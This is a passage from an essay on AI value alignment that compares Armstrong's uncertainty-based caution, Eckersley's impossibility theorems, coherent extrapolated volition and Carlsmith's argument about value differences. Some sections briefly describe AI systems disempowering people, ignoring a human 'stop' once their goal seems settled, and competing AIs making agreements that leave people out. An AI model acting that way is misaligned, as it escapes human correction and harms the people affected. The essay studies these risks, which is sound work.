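The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that a maximiser can behave cautiously if its objective includes everything its designers know about their ignorance. In his example, people certainly care about five features of the world and about 100 of another 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending *x* on a feature raises that feature from 0 to √*x*.

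The table works through the simplest version, with three objectives.

| What the AI maximises | Each known feature | Each other feature | Average of the 105 that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known features | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

An AI designed to allow for features missing from its objective will not let them fall to zero. If the features are people, an AI that treats its list of members as incomplete will leave something for everyone who might belong on it. Armstrong then makes some features much harder to raise. An AI that maximises the expected average almost ignores those, so he prefers one that maximises the expected minimum. When only a few features are hard to raise, even this AI mostly acts as if people don't care about them. With 40 such features, there is about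 a 99 per cent chance that people care about at least one, so the AI raises all features equally.

The extra caution comes from changing the aggregation rule from an average to a minimum. This brings back Carla's problem, because each expensive feature holds down all the others, and the more expensive features there are, the lower everything ends up. The uncertainty itself deals with a different fault, a record that leaves things out, and it requires somebody to list the 1,000 candidates. Armstrong concedes that designers may not have such a list and may not know whether people want a feature to be high or low. Readers added that the model leaves out people who game the objective, and that a real AI might face too many candidates to calculate with.

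### Uncertainty about the rule

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* applies uncertainty to the rule itself. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations must accept at least one of six conclusions that most people find very hard to believe. One is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Another, the Sadistic Conclusion, is that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else. His proof uses a cycle of populations in which widely held principles require each to be better than the next.

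Eckersley responds by dropping the requirement for a complete ranking, so the objective can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because settling all but one would also settle the last. For example, if A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, then A is better than D.

The objective could instead give each complete ranking a probability of being right. Every such ranking breaks at least one comparison in the circle, so the comparisons' chances of being broken add up to at least 1. In a circle of *n* + 1 comparisons, the principle behind at least one of them has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) or more of being broken. With four comparisons, that minimum is 25 per cent. In Condorcet's circle of three voting blocs, following a randomly chosen voter breaks each of the three majority preferences with a probability of exactly one third,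 the lowest possible under the same formula.

This proposal addresses rule faults because it makes the AI hesitate where reasonable rules conflict, even when the data are good. It is harder to decide what the AI should do next. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, and looking for an option that is clearly better. He also suggests acting on the most likely answer only if it leads by some margin. If the AI instead maximised the average of several rules' scores, the sum of utilities could outweigh the other rules whenever a utility monster was available, and someone would have to choose exchange rates between the rules.

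Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second seems doubtful, because money and control are useful for almost any objective, so an agent unsure of its objective could still have a reason to gather both.

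### When the uncertainty runs out

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's uncertainty about its goal can keep it cautious for long, because learning removes the uncertainty without correcting the designers' mistakes. His example is an AI whose designers define human values by some formula about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about the formula and holds back. Later it scans a brain and works out the formula's exact answer, which is to give everybody heroin. After that, it learns nothing new from the shouting. Similarly, an AI that satisfies majorities might listen to Dev's protests only until it could predict everyone's vote.

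Designers could try to make the AI's uncertainty about its goal permanent. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence can settle what the goal is, protests can't count as evidence either. An AI cautious enough to avoid every possible mistake might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that looked safe.

This is a strong reply to Armstrong, whose AI could eventually find out which 100 features matter. It is weaker against Eckersley, because better knowledge of brains wouldn't resolve a circle of conflicting principles. A system can also be told to consult people whether or not it expects to learn from them, but if those people disagree, it needs a rule for combining their answers.

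### Acting only where people agree

People care about fairness as well as their own projects, and a collective objective could count that. In the town, the park beats the clinic by one vote, and Ana gains 2 points from the park while the other four lose 11 between them. If she gave their welfare more than 18 per cent of the weight she gives her own, she would vote for the clinic and it would win. A perfect record of preferences would include this concern for others, so leaving it out is a measurement error. Counting it also reduces some rule faults if the concern is strong enough.

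A bolder proposal, which Arbital describes as part of coherent extrapolated volition, is to let the AI act only where people's wishes agree. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone if people's wishes about them differ. This deals with rule faults because the AI no longer applies the rule to contested questions.

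How much a requirement for agreement protects people depends on how many must agree. If 90 per cent is enough, they can agree to harm the other 10 per cent. A 99 per cent threshold still leaves a group of up to 80 million people worldwide unprotected. Requiring everyone to agree protects everyone, but it also lets any fanatic veto a decision.

What the AI has left to decide also depends on the question. Suppose the town's five residents would each get nothing if nobody spent the money. They all prefer any of the three projects to that, so they agree that the town should build something. But they don't all rank any two of the projects the same way, so the AI still has to decide which one to build.

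For such cases Arbital suggests finding something that one person likes and the other can tolerate, then deciding who wins by a coin flip or similar method. A lottery between the three projects gives every resident a respectable expected utility of between 4.67 and 5.33. With more options, the result can be much less fair. If five people have 10 units each and an AI can double the total, all five would prefer a split in which one of them gets 59.96 and the others get 10.01 each over no change.

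The AI could limit itself to preventing disasters and let people settle everything else through existing institutions. That is probably the safest reading of the proposal. But as one commenter on the Arbital page points out, many people have wishes about the world as well as about their own lives, and fulfilling any of those takes resources that somebody else wants. If the AI stays out of the dispute, the resources stay with whoever holds them now.

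### When a strange result is the right one

Some defenders would accept the extreme, arguing that if the objective is correct, its highest-ranked outcome is the best one, and people's horror shows only how much they still have to learn. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build an AI to do what they would want on reflection, and are dismayed that the result contains no glorious deaths in battle. A veto would have let them reject that result and keep their mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has friends who would welcome a universe full of bliss without variety, or happy lives in a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky counts as the loss of nearly everything valuable.

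The objection applies only to rule faults, since someone who trusts the rule still wants accurate data. Its weakness is that designers have to know the objective is correct before they look at the extreme, and their evidence comes from ordinary cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good because people built them all to fit those judgements. The systems diverge wildly at their limits, so their success in ordinary cases is little evidence of which to trust there.

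Horror at a rule's optimum is still some evidence that the rule is faulty. Suppose designers are 95 per cent sure that a rule is correct, and think that a correct rule would have a horrifying optimum 10 per cent of the time and a faulty one 60 per cent of the time. Seeing a horrifying optimum should lower their confidence to 76 per cent. That would justify delaying any irreversible step, but not abandoning the rule. Similarly, although some philosophers defend the Repugnant Conclusion, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build it into an AI while people are so unsure about it and have reached no political agreement.

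### If small differences are fatal, so are other people

Carlsmith argues that a common reason for fearing advanced AI also applies to people. If extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal leaves almost nothing of value, then most humans, given unlimited power, would be as bad for each other as the AI that makes paperclips, because their values differ too. Everyone's values might converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Taken far enough, the argument would give people reason to distrust even their own future selves, whose values may shift after they read a book or fall in love.

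He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better than paperclips. A calculation suggests where the premise goes too far. Suppose Ana and Dev care about the same goods, none of which can have negative value, and their weights on each good differ by a factor of at most 1.1. Ana takes control and picks her favourite outcome. Dev values it at least 1/1.1 times as much as she does. She values it at least as much as Dev's favourite, which she values at least 1/1.1 times as much as he does. So Dev gets at least 1/1.21, or about 83 per cent, of the value of his own favourite, however hard Ana optimises.

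The guarantee disappears if Dev cares about something to which Ana gives no weight, such as his own welfare, or if outcomes can be worse than nothing. Carlsmith's example is a pair of utilitarians who agree about most things, except that one wants as much happiness as possible and the other only wants to prevent suffering. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Slight differences in emphasis are therefore tolerable, but omitting or reversing a value may not be. The amplification argument relies only on the narrower claim that a particular rule ranks a bad outcome first, so Carlsmith's challenge weakens careless versions of it more than careful ones.

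It also points to another remedy, a balance of power. Human societies never had a single objective that everyone shared, and they relied partly on this balance so that nobody had to trust their neighbours with all the power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay made a related point about population growth. Each new person has different values and reduces everybody else's share of power, yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. Different values seem to do limited harm among people who trade, obey laws and can resist each other.

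A balance of power helps against both measurement errors and rule faults, because it limits how far anyone can pursue an objective. But Carlsmith warns that AI may upset the balance, and that a world of many competing AIs isn't safe merely because no single AI rules it. If all the power belongs to systems indifferent to people, they may make agreements with each other that leave people out.
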